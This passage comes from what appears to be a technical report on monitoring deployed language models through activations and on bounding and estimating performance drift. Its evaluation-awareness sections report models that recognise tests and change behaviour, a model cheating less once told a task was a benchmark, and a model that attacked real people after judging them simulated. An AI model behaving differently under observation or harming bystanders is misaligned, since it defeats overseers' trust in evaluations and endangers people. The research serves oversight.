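Topic explains little of this difference. Suh and Chang selected subsets of three collections so that each pair matched in subject, what users wanted done, how they followed up, and the number and length of messages. The probe's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%. Matching an evaluation's topics to usage statistics would probably leave most of the detectable difference.

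Some of that difference matters for performance. Suh and Chang also trained user models, which simulate the human side of a conversation, on each collection. For each of the 21 pairs, they calculated a transfer gap, which is how much worse a user model trained on one collection predicts the other's messages than a user model trained on that other collection. The gap tended to be larger for pairs that the probe separated more accurately, with a correlation of 0.80 for user models built on Llama and 0.86 for those built on Qwen.

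This is encouraging for activation monitoring because a distance that needs no labels correlated with a loss of performance. But the loss was in predicting what users write, not in answering them correctly. The 21 pairs also come from only seven collections. One collection, the crowdworkers' conversations, is in six of the pairs, which were the easiest to separate and had some of the largest gaps. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme pairs, were somewhat lower, at 0.72 and 0.81.

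In a further experiment, Suh and Chang had each user model present the same 100 school mathematics problems to an assistant in short messages over several turns. As the assistant, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solved between 9.6% and 26.8% of the problems, depending on which collection the user model was trained on. It did about as well as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one user model and led it by ten points with another. Some user models may have left out parts of the problems, which would make the task harder as well as changing the wording. Real users also leave out details, and a benchmark that states each problem in full doesn't test how an assistant handles that.

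### The same prompts through an API and a chatbot

Scores can differ at release even when the inputs are identical. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on items from nine benchmarks. They sent each item to the developer API and the chatbot website within seconds of each other. Average accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API.

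Some differences were much larger than the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the chatbot on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with the person telling the story regardless of what they did. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by 5.1 points through the API but fell slightly behind it in the chatbot. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the API and chatbot rankings of the seven systems averaged only 0.52.

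Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made repeated answers about as inconsistent as the chatbots' but barely reduced the average size of the accuracy gap, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (Both figures are larger than 3.4 because they measure the gap regardless of which side scored higher.) Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning significantly affected one model on one benchmark. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the website used the same weights, so part of the gap may come from different models.

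Comparing activations from the evaluation with those from real use could reveal this gap, but the evaluation would have to run in the deployed product. Rerunning it through an API with a copy of the system prompt may not be enough.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the evaluation measures behaviour that users won't see, even if the tasks are realistic.

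Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tested whether the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts. Their simplest probe used questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each paired with the answers yes and no. The difference between the average activations for the two answers gives a direction in activation space, and projecting a new prompt's activations onto it gives a score for how test-like the prompt is. On a public set of test and deployment prompts, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, and the best of six probes reached 0.829. A random direction scored 0.517, and prompt length alone scored 0.584. On four sets of deception tests, the simplest probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like, depending on the set.

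*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt what such probes measure. One is the public prompt set on which several groups have scored their probes. Its test prompts are multiple-choice questions and its deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that Noël trained on word counts alone separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe could score well on this set by detecting a prompt's format. Nguyen and colleagues found an error of this kind in their own results, where the probe responded to mathematics questions from real users as if they came from a benchmark. Noël's classifier had the advantage of training on the labels, so its score doesn't show that word counts beat the probes.

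The other reason is that the direction depends on how the researcher words the prompts. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, put the same task text into each, and computed a direction for each of the 36 combinations. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

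The wording also changed whether probe scores appeared to rise or fall with model size, a question on which two earlier studies had disagreed. Noël kept one test wording, varied the ordinary-use wording, and found correlations between score and size of −0.82, −0.02 and +0.94 across the same four models. Four models are very few, but each wording's trend held up when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the scoring prompts. Under a favourable assumption about how much models really differ, comparing them reliably would take about nine wordings, but most studies use one.

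A monitor shouldn't treat movement along a single "evaluation awareness" direction as a measure of whether a model recognises tests, because another equally reasonable wording could have given a different result. Models may still recognise tests.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently in it

Models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence that they recognize tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show whether this changed the model's behavior.

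In its audit of the released model, Anthropic looked for a link between test awareness and behaviour. Investigators read each transcript with interpretability tools, which translate activations into a form people can examine. They found signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made behaviour better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the evaluation result for the effect.

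Experiments that change only what a model is told give mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models as agents on long tasks where they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed success rates substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. One explanation is that models often guess the purpose of a test incorrectly.

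The lack of effect from announcing the evaluation is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a task already resembles a test, the model may have inferred that it is one. The result also may not hold for every model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and its author calls it tentative. Still, it suggests that a model's reaction to being tested can change between versions, so an estimate from one version shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next.

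Models can also mistake real use for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Test-like activations therefore don't prove that a model's actions have no real consequences.

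### Two explanations for a large baseline

A large distance between evaluation data and early real use could mean that the two differ in topic, style or difficulty. The evaluation could then still be accurate for the kinds of request it covers, and reweighting it might correct the score. The distance could also mean that the model processes tests differently because it recognises them, in which case even a mix of tasks that perfectly matched real use would give the wrong score.

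Researchers can separate these explanations by varying the task and the framing independently. They would present some evaluation tasks and some real requests, each once as a test and once as ordinary use, and score the answers. Suppose a model scores 90% on its evaluation and 75% in early use. The scores for evaluation tasks presented as ordinary use and real requests presented as tests could look like either of these columns.

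| Task and framing | Tasks differ | Model treats tests differently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation task, presented as a test | 90% | 90% |
| Evaluation task, presented as ordinary use | 89% | 76% |
| Real request, presented as a test | 76% | 89% |
| Real request, presented as ordinary use | 75% | 75% |

Comparing evaluation data with real traffic supplies only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both columns, so the middle rows are needed to settle the question. Recording activations in all four conditions would also show how much of the baseline distance comes from the tasks and how much from the framing. If the framing changes the activations but not the scores, that part of the distance is irrelevant to the evaluation result.

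The experiment must use identical task text across framings, because most of the difference between Suh and Chang's collections remained after they were matched by topic. Each framing also needs many wordings, based on Noël's results, and these should state different purposes, based on Hsu and Arnesen's. Any added text changes activations, so the experiment needs control lines of similar length that don't mention testing. The hardest condition to create is an evaluation task that looks like ordinary use, because an implausible scenario alone can reveal that it is a test. Presenting real requests as tests is easier, and a change in scores there would show that the framing matters.

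### Why a monitor needs two reference sets

Most developers won't run this experiment for every evaluation, and those who do will still find some baseline difference between the evaluation data and real use. Developers can account for this difference by keeping two reference sets: the original evaluation data and a sample of real requests from the first weeks after release. For the second set, they would store the activations and have reviewers label a few hundred responses.

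The evaluation data alone are a poor reference for detecting change. Suppose the MMD between the evaluation data and early use is 0.40, and three months later the MMD between the evaluation data and current use is also 0.40. The requests may have stayed the same, or they may now be quite different but happen to be equally far from the evaluation data. To distinguish these cases, we can measure the MMD between early and current use, which is close to zero if little has changed and larger, say 0.15, if the requests are different. If the MMD between the evaluation data and current use has also fallen to 0.25, the requests have become more like the evaluation data, and the old result may apply better than it did at release.

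Data from early use can't replace an evaluation, because a few hundred harmless responses show almost nothing about attacks that no user has tried yet. An adversarial evaluation tests some of those attacks, so its results become more relevant if real requests start to resemble its prompts.

The labels matter because the evaluation score may not apply even at release. In the earlier example, the model scored 88% on its evaluation and 74% in use. If those users were there from the first day, a monitor that compared later traffic with unlabelled early traffic would detect no change, even though about a quarter of the answers were wrong. Labelling 400 early responses would estimate the true score to within about 4 points, which is enough to tell 74% from 88%. Later monitoring would then check whether that estimate still applies. Reviewers label recorded responses, so their work can't give the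 model any cue that it is being tested.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations alongside monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment. Hsu and Arnesen write that they are starting to track the gap between evaluation and production directly. Neither approach depends on activations, but both could supply the labelled real-use results that an activation monitor needs.

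The early sample has biases of its own. It should cover several full weeks, given how much Anthropic's mix of conversations changed between weekdays and weekends. Reviewers should also remove any attacks they find, since a few per cent of attack queries in the reference data was enough to spoil Liu and colleagues' detector. Early users may also use a product differently from later ones. A growing distance from early use could then mean only that the product is gaining its normal customers, and only new labels would show whether the model works equally well for them.

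## How far can performance fall when activations diverge?

While waiting for new labels, a developer whose monitor shows a growing distance may want to know how much worse the model could have become. Learning theory provides bounds on how far a score can fall, given a distance and one or more assumptions. Most come from research on domain adaptation, where a model learns from one kind of data and then works on another. For language models, the bounds tend to be very loose or to depend on assumptions that nobody can check without labels.

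### The total variation bound

The simplest bound applies to any score between 0 and 1. Let s(z) be the model's expected score on inputs with activation z. Assume that s(z) is the same in evaluation and in deployment, so that only the mix of activations has changed. The performance gap is then

gap = ∫ s(z) × (p_eval(z) − p_dep(z)) dz,

where p_eval and p_dep are the densities of activations in the two settings. The gap is largest if s(z) is 1 wherever activations have become rarer and 0 wherever they have become more common. In that case the integral equals the total variation distance, so the gap can never exceed that distance.

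In the earlier example, deployment activations had moved by half a standard deviation along one direction, and total variation was 0.197. An 88% score could therefore fall to about 68%. The same bound is much less useful for harm rates, because it adds 19.7 points however rare the harm is. A measured harm rate of 0.1% could rise to 19.8%, almost 200 times as high.

These worst cases can occur for some distributions. For example, if 19.7% of deployment inputs had activations that never occurred in the evaluation, the model could fail on all of them. The two bell curves in the example don't allow this, because each region of activations becomes more common only by a limited factor. The rate of a harm that affects 0.1% of evaluation inputs would rise most if the harm occurred in the top 0.1% of the evaluation curve. That region contains 0.48% of the deployment curve, so the rate could rise at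 most about fivefold. By the same reasoning, the 88% score could fall only to 75%. But this calculation requires knowing the ratio of the two densities everywhere, including in the far tail, where a sample of 1,000 evaluation inputs would contain about one point.

Published versions of the bound differ in scale. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) presents one that defines the distance as twice the total variation used here and adds a term for any change in the right answers. Even if that term is zero, the 88% score could fall to 49% under this version.

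### What happens in full activation space

The distance of 0.197 was measured along a single direction. With full activation vectors, a classifier can often tell the two sets apart almost perfectly. For example, Suh and Chang used a probe to show that shared conversations and crowdworkers' conversations were at least 0.94 apart. At that distance, the bound allows an 88% score to fall to zero. Even the two WildChat releases they compared were at least 0.26 apart, which allows a fall from 88% to 62%.

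Using a classifier to supply the distance is also a problem, because its accuracy gives a lower limit on total variation and the bound needs an upper limit. A poorly trained classifier would make the two sets look more similar than they are and understate the worst-case drop in performance.

An analyst can reduce the distance by keeping fewer dimensions, since discarding information never increases total variation. But this makes the assumption about s(z) harder to satisfy. For example, if z is only the length of the prompt, users can switch from summaries to tax calculations in a way that lowers the expected score at each length but leaves the distribution of z the same.

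The assumption can also fail when the whole vector is kept. A last-layer vector largely determines the next token, so a correct "Paris" and an incorrect "Paris" can have similar activations. If questions that the model wrongly answers with "Paris" become more common, the expected score at those activations falls, even though the activations barely change.

### The Ben-David bound

Total variation counts differences in regions of any shape. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound for yes-or-no decisions that counts differences only in regions where two classifiers from a chosen class disagree. For a language model, a linear classifier on the activations might decide whether to refuse a request.

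Let H be the class of classifiers and h the one in use. Let err_eval(h) and err_dep(h) be its error rates on evaluation and deployment data, and let dis_eval(h, h′) and dis_dep(h, h′) be the share of inputs in each on which two classifiers disagree. The divergence D is the largest difference between dis_eval and dis_dep over all pairs in H, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Redko and colleagues use a divergence twice as large and halve it in the bound, which gives the same result.

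Finally, let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest total error on the two sets, and let λ be that total, err_eval(h*) + err_dep(h*). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) outlines the proof, which compares h with h* in three steps.

1. If h is wrong on a deployment input, either it disagrees with h* or h* is wrong too. Therefore err_dep(h) ≤ dis_dep(h, h*) + err_dep(h*).
2. By the definition of D, dis_dep(h, h*) ≤ dis_eval(h, h*) + D.
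3. On evaluation data, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Therefore dis_eval(h, h*) ≤ err_eval(h) + err_eval(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before gives

err_dep(h) ≤ err_eval(h) + D + λ.

With an evaluation error of 12%, a divergence of 0.05 and a λ of 0.04, the deployment error is at most 21%.

The bound is hard to use because λ includes the error of h* on deployment data. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, where every label flips, any classifier's errors before and after the flip add up to 100%, so λ is 1. A classifier with a 3% error before the flip, for example, has a 97% error after it. Without the flip, λ could be close to 0, and a developer can't tell from the unlabelled pictures which value is correct. Redko and colleagues say λ can't be estimated without at least some deployment labels. A developer who had those labels could use them to measure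 the model's error directly, without the bound.

The divergence is also hard to estimate. Redko and colleagues give an allowance for sampling error that depends on the flexibility of the class H. For linear classifiers on 4,096 coordinates, with 10,000 inputs in each set, the allowance is about 11, although the error itself can't exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.05 would take more than a billion inputs in each set.

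A smaller class of classifiers, or a representation in which the two sets look alike, would reduce D. Zhao warns that training a representation to hide which set an input came from can also raise λ, because it may remove information needed for the right answer. Choosing a layer because its distances are small carries the same risk.

### Wasserstein bounds

Total variation ignores how far activations move. If every vector moved a tiny distance to a place where no evaluation vector had been, total variation would be 1, even though the model might behave almost exactly as before. A Wasserstein bound avoids this by assuming that the expected score changes gradually. The assumption, called a Lipschitz condition, is that

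|s(z) − s(z′)| ≤ β × ‖z − z′‖

for every pair of activations, where β is the largest change in score per unit of distance. Matching the evaluation activations to the deployment ones requires an average movement equal to the Wasserstein-1 distance, and each point's expected score changes by at most β times the distance it moves. The performance gap is therefore at most β times the Wasserstein distance. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) gives this bound for a model's loss, and notes that the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation if all distinct points count as equally far apart.

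In the one-dimensional example the distance is 0.5. If β were 0.2, the score could fall by at most 10 points. Rescaling the activations wouldn't affect this limit, because multiplying them by ten would raise the distance to 5 and lower β to 0.02.

*Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) places the condition on the classifiers instead. If no classifier's output changes by more than K per unit of distance, the difference between two classifiers' outputs changes by at most 2K per unit. The term D in the Ben-David argument then becomes 2K times the Wasserstein distance, while λ remains. An earlier bound in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) requires the classifiers to belong to a space of functions built from a kernel, which is a more restrictive condition.

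Nobody knows β for a language model. Comparing scores on neighbouring evaluation inputs shows how quickly the score changes near those inputs, but it could change faster in the regions where deployment inputs have moved. Right-or-wrong scores can also jump. Near the boundary between refusing and complying, a very small change in activations may turn a harmless response into a harmful one, which makes β very large.

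Sampling error makes the problem worse in high dimensions. For the 4,096 coordinates of independent noise used earlier, two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution would have a measured Wasserstein distance close to 90, although the true distance is zero. With β at 0.2, the bound would then allow a fall of about 1,800 points on a 100-point scale. Real activations vary in fewer directions, so the excess would be smaller, but the measured distance would still be too large.

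### Searching for the worst plausible labels

The Ben-David bound covers every classifier in a class, but a developer needs a bound only for the deployed model. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) focus on a single model in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on evaluation data and disagree with it on deployment data. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the critic disagrees with the model on deployment data minus the rate on evaluation data.

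To see why this helps, imagine that the critic's answers were the right ones. The discrepancy would then be exactly the increase in the model's error. The real right answers are unknown, but Rosenfeld and Garg assume that they produce no larger an increase than the critic does. Under that assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err_dep ≤ err_eval + discrepancy + √((n_eval + 4n_dep) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_eval × n_dep)),

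where n_eval and n_dep are the numbers of inputs and the last term allows for sampling error. Suppose the model's evaluation error is 12%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of evaluation inputs and 15% of deployment inputs. The discrepancy is 12 points. With 10,000 inputs in each set and δ at 0.01, the sampling allowance is 3.4 points, so the deployment error is at most 27.4%.

The reason for the assumption is that the right answers don't depend on the model, whereas the critic is trained specifically to make the model look bad. A simple critic should therefore make the model look worse than the right answers do. This is plausible, but Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The evidence for it therefore has to come from experiments.

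In tests on 11 image datasets, the limits held for 98.9% of the shifts for models trained in ordinary ways when the critic used the model's logits, the scores it gives each possible answer. Four methods that estimate accuracy without trying to bound it overestimated it in 70% to 88% of cases. The limits held only 75% of the time for models trained to make the two sets of activations indistinguishable. Such training removes the differences that a critic needs in order to disagree on one set and agree on the other.

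### ODD and the overlap between the two sets

Evaluation and deployment data usually overlap, so the critic has to learn both to agree and to disagree with the model on the shared inputs. Mishra and Liu (2025) found in *ODD* that this conflict makes critics disagree more than they need to, which makes the limit too pessimistic. Their method is called overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy.

1. Train a classifier to distinguish evaluation inputs from deployment inputs.
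2. Give each deployment input a weight equal to that classifier's probability that it comes from deployment. Inputs that resemble evaluation data get low weights.
3. Start the critic as a copy of the model's own classifier. Train it to agree with the model on evaluation inputs and to disagree on deployment inputs in proportion to their weights.
4. Repeat the training, keep the critic with the largest discrepancy, and put its discrepancy into the bound.

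The assumption about the critic now only needs to hold outside the overlap. Mishra and Liu assume that inside the overlap, the model is wrong no more often in deployment than in evaluation. They also assume that the right answer to a given input has not changed.

They compared the two methods on ten of the image datasets. The results below leave out models trained to hide the difference between the sets. The last column gives the average distance between the limit and the true accuracy.

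| Method | Limits that held | Average distance from true accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement discrepancy, full features | 100% | 28.4 points |
| ODD, full features | 98.9% | 25.4 points |
| Disagreement discrepancy, logits | 98.9% | 15.3 points |
| ODD, logits | 93.4% | 11.9 points |
| Disagreement discrepancy, logits, no sampling allowance | 68.1% | 10.0 points |
| ODD, logits, no sampling allowance | 49.5% | 9.4 points |

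ODD gave tighter limits, but they were less reliable. Mishra and Liu set δ to 0.01, which should allow about 1% of limits to fail, but 6.6% of the limits ODD computed from logits failed. They suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap. When ODD's limits failed, they overstated accuracy by about 3 points on average. Limits computed from features, which are activations from inside the network, were the safest but the least informative.

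Mishra and Liu ran one test on text, using comments from CivilComments, a dataset labelled for toxicity. They turned the comments into vectors with BERT, an older language model. A linear classifier trained on comments without the dataset's label for Black identity was about 75% accurate on similar comments and about 65% accurate on comments with that label. Disagreement discrepancy gave a lower limit of about 58% for the second figure, and ODD gave about 63%. This test is close to what an activation monitor would need, but it covers only one shift in a two-way classification task. The method doesn't yet work for free-form answers, because two differently worded answers can both be right. Mishra and Liu leave language models to future work.

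ODD also depends on the representation to identify the overlap. If deployment requests are harder in a way that the activations don't reflect, the classifier in step 1 treats them as familiar and ODD gives their possible errors little weight.

### What reweighting by activations leaves out

Importance weighting corrects the old score instead of bounding how far it can fall. In the opening example, counting summaries at half weight and tax calculations at triple weight turned the 88% score into the correct 74%. With activations, each evaluation result gets a weight equal to the density of its activation vector in deployment divided by that vector's density in evaluation. A classifier test can supply these weights. If the two sets are the same size and a well-calibrated classifier gives a vector a 75% chance of coming from deployment, the vector's weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

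A doubly robust estimate adds a second model, which predicts the score from the activation. The analyst averages its predictions over deployment inputs, then adds the weighted average of its errors on evaluation inputs. The result is correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct. For example, if the second model wrongly predicts 80% for every request, its errors are +15 points on summaries and −20 on tax calculations. Their weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 × 15 − 0.2 × 3 × 20 = −6 points, so the estimate is again 74%.

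Neither part helps if the activations omit something that matters. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish omitted information that is outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, from information that is in the text but missing from the representation.

Suppose half the tax calculations in the evaluation were routine, with 80% accuracy, and half were hard, with 40% accuracy. Their average is still 60%. In deployment, three quarters are hard, so accuracy on tax calculations falls to 50% and the overall score to 68%. If the activations don't separate routine from hard calculations, the weights and predictions are the same as before, and the estimate remains 74%.

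Lin and colleagues give a limit on this error:

|estimated loss − true loss| ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

Here the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let g and w be the expected loss and the weight calculated from activations alone, and let g_full and w_full be the same quantities calculated from all the relevant information. All averages are over evaluation inputs.

| Factor | Definition | In the example | Can a developer estimate it? |
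| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ² | Average of (loss − g)² | 0.086 | Yes, from labelled evaluation data |
| ν² | Average of w² | 2.0 | Yes, from both sets of activations |
| C_Y² | Average of (g_full − g)², divided by σ² | 0.093 | No, but it is at most 1 |
| C_D² | (Average of w_full² − average of w²), divided by ν² | 0.225 | No, and it has no upper limit |
| ρ | Correlation between g_full − g and w_full − w | 1 | No, but it is between −1 and 1 |

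In words, σ measures how poorly activations predict the loss, and ν measures how uneven the weights are. C_Y measures how much the omitted information would improve the predictions, and C_D how much it would change the weights. The correlation ρ matters because an omission distorts the score only if the requests that became more common are also easier or harder than the activations suggest. (The paper's definition of ρ prints a squared correlation, but the inequality needs the correlation itself.)

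Multiplying ρ by the square roots of the first four factors gives 0.06, exactly the 6-point difference between 74% and 68%. A real developer would know only σ and ν. They could set ρ and C_Y to their maximum of 1, but they would still have to guess C_D, and a large enough C_D allows any error. The bound also assumes that, given all the relevant information, the right answers are the same in deployment as in the evaluation, and that every kind of deployment input could have occurred in the evaluation.

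Lin and colleagues suggest choosing the unknown factors by experiment. An analyst removes some features from the representation, measures how much the predictions and weights change, and uses those changes as a guide to what might be missing. This is reasonable if the missing information is about as important as the features removed, but nothing in the data guarantees that.

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues moved GPT-4.1 from MATH, a set of competition problems it had probably seen in training, to two altered versions of the problems. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning required. They made doubly robust estimates using word lists, three older language models and GPT-4.1 itself. The estimates were too optimistic on both versions, and more so where the reasoning had changed.

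Small distances between representations can mislead. For most of the representations, ν² was close to 1 on the harder problems, which Lin and colleagues interpret as almost perfect overlap with the originals, even though these problems were substantially harder for GPT-4.1. The estimate based on GPT-4.1 showed a much larger difference between the two sets and seemed to omit the least. The researchers used GPT-4.1 through its API, which doesn't provide activations, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-4.1's activations would have done.

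They then increased the product ρC_YC_D until the worst case matched the true performance. This measures how much each representation missed, but it requires labels from the new problems, so it could not have predicted the drop.

Lin and colleagues also trained small models to do well in the worst case instead of on the standard estimate. The gain was greatest with the product set at 0.8 on a dataset about the emotional tone of sentences, and at 0.06 on a hate-speech dataset. In both cases, larger values eventually made performance worse. In the tax example, these settings would mean allowances of 33 points and 2.5 points, so a value that worked for one application is a poor guide to another.

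### What a bound can support

Suppose a developer needs a model's accuracy to stay above 80%. If a bound puts the worst case at 83%, the old result can still support continued use, as long as the developer states the assumptions and has reason to believe them. One way to check is to calculate the bound for each past month with labels and count how often the true accuracy stayed above it. A bound that failed in two months out of twelve shouldn't count as a 99% guarantee, even if the formula used δ = 0.01.

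The starting score should come from a labelled sample of early use where possible, because evaluation data are often too different from real traffic for the bound to be informative. If the early score is 74%, the margin for the limited number of labels is 4 points, and the total variation is at most 0.05 (5 points), the worst case is 74 − 4 − 5 = 65%.

If the worst case falls below what the developer needs, the bound supports only a warning, because actual accuracy may be higher. With a limit of 68%, accuracy may still be 88% or may have risen. The appropriate response is to label some recent requests, starting with those whose activations are least like the reference data.

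A bound supports no conclusion if it allows a score of zero or if its assumptions are known to be false. Bounds on rare harms usually have this problem. To show that a harm rate of 0.1% has not risen above 0.5%, a developer using the total variation bound would need a distance of at most 0.004. In Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, the sampling allowance alone is 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 inputs in each set, or 34 times the original harm rate. The developer instead needs evidence that no kind of request has become more than five times as common, or a direct search for harmful responses in recent traffic.

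## Can the score on new inputs be estimated without labels?

Researchers have estimated the accuracy of classifiers, mostly image classifiers, on new, unlabelled data to within a few percentage points. Each method works for some kinds of shift and fails for others, and the unlabelled data alone aren't enough to tell which kind has occurred.

Unlike the bounds in the previous section, an estimate is a single best guess that can be too high or too low. If a model scored 88% on its evaluation, a bound might put its current accuracy at no less than 68%, while an estimate might put it at 84%. A developer who can tolerate a loss of five points only needs to know whether accuracy has fallen below 83%. The estimate of 84% isn't precise enough to decide this if such estimates are typically off by three points. The developer needs a test of whether the score has fallen by more than a set margin, with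 a known rate of wrong decisions.

### Confidence thresholds

A classifier gives every possible answer a probability, and the largest of these is its confidence. Its average confidence on the new inputs is a simple estimate of its accuracy on them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more accurate estimate, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC).

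1. Run the classifier on the labelled evaluation data and record its confidence on each input.
2. Choose the cut-off so that the share of evaluation inputs below it matches the error rate. With an error rate of 12%, 12% of the inputs fall below.
3. Run the classifier on the deployment data and count the share below the same cut-off. If it is 20%, the estimated error is 20% and the estimated accuracy is 80%.

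The classifier gets some inputs right with confidence below the cut-off and others wrong with confidence above it. Step 2 makes these two groups the same size on the evaluation data, so the estimated error there equals the true error. On the deployment data the groups may differ in size, and the estimated error minus the true error then equals the share of inputs in the first group minus the share in the second.

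| Out of 1,000 inputs | Evaluation | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below the cut-off and wrong | 70 | 150 |
| Below the cut-off and right | 50 | 50 |
| Above the cut-off and wrong | 50 | 160 |
| Above the cut-off and right | 830 | 640 |
| Estimated error | 12% | 20% |
| True error | 12% | 31% |

In this example the classifier has become miscalibrated. A calibrated classifier is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. On the deployment data, this one gives 160 wrong answers with high confidence, and the estimated error is 11 points too low. Overconfidence affects the ATC estimate less when it is the same on both datasets. If the classifier always reported 95% confidence where 85% was justified, average confidence would be ten points too high, but the ATC cut-off would move up too.

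Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by one number chosen on labelled evaluation data. On natural variants of ImageNet, a large image collection, this cut the typical error of the average-confidence estimate from 18.1 points to 6.0, and that of the ATC estimate from 2.1 to 0.8. But the number may no longer fit after a shift.

Garg and colleagues found the largest errors where classes contained kinds of object the model had not seen in training. On Living-17, a set of animal pictures, ATC was off by 4.2 points for familiar kinds and 11.4 for new ones. With DistilBERT, a small language model, the error was 1.6 points on Amazon reviews and about 7 on online comments labelled for toxicity.

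A simple theoretical case helps explain this pattern. Suppose a classifier relies partly on a feature that determines the answer and partly on one that is only correlated with the answer. ATC estimates accuracy correctly however much that correlation weakens or strengthens. But it overestimates accuracy if the inputs that are easiest to judge by the first feature disappear.

### Why no method works for every shift

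Garg and colleagues also proved that this kind of failure is unavoidable. Even with complete knowledge of the labeled evaluation data and the distribution of deployment inputs, an evaluator can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if exactly one set of deployment labels is consistent with that knowledge and any assumptions about the shift. If two sets are consistent, some classifier agrees with one more than the other, so its accuracy depends on which set is correct, and the evaluator can't tell which one is.

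Suppose a filter flags every message that contains a swear word. Half of the evaluation messages are abusive. Swear words appear in 90% of the abusive messages and 30% of the others, so the filter is right 80% of the time. In deployment, the share of messages with swear words rises from 60% to 78%. This rise has at least two possible explanations.

People may be swearing more, while a message with a swear word is as likely to be abusive as before, which is called covariate shift. The filter is right on 75% of messages with swear words and 87.5% of those without, so its accuracy falls to 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 87.5%, or about 78%.

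Alternatively, abuse may have become more common while abusive and ordinary messages each look the same as before, which is called label shift. In that case, abuse must have risen from 50% to 80% of messages, and the filter's accuracy has increased to 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 70% = 86%.

The unlabelled messages are the same in both cases, so any method that correctly returns 78% for the first must be wrong by 8 points for the second. Unlike the earlier impossibility theorems, this result applies directly to scoring a finished classifier. It means that a good record on past shifts is evidence only about similar shifts, though it doesn't mean that estimates are usually bad.

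### Learning accuracy from distance

Activations come in more directly when analysts learn from past shifts how accuracy changes with distance.

1. Collect many labelled datasets that differ from the evaluation data, for example by blurring or darkening its images.
2. For each one, measure the model's accuracy and the distance between its activations and those on the evaluation data.
3. Fit a line or curve that predicts accuracy from distance.
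4. Measure the distance for the unlabelled deployment data and read off the predicted accuracy.

If datasets at distances 1, 2 and 3 had accuracies of 84%, 80% and 76%, the prediction at 2.5 would be 78%. This assumes that the new shift lowers accuracy by as much per unit of distance as the old ones did. The rule would wrongly predict a fall in the earlier example, where traffic moved towards easy requests and the score rose.

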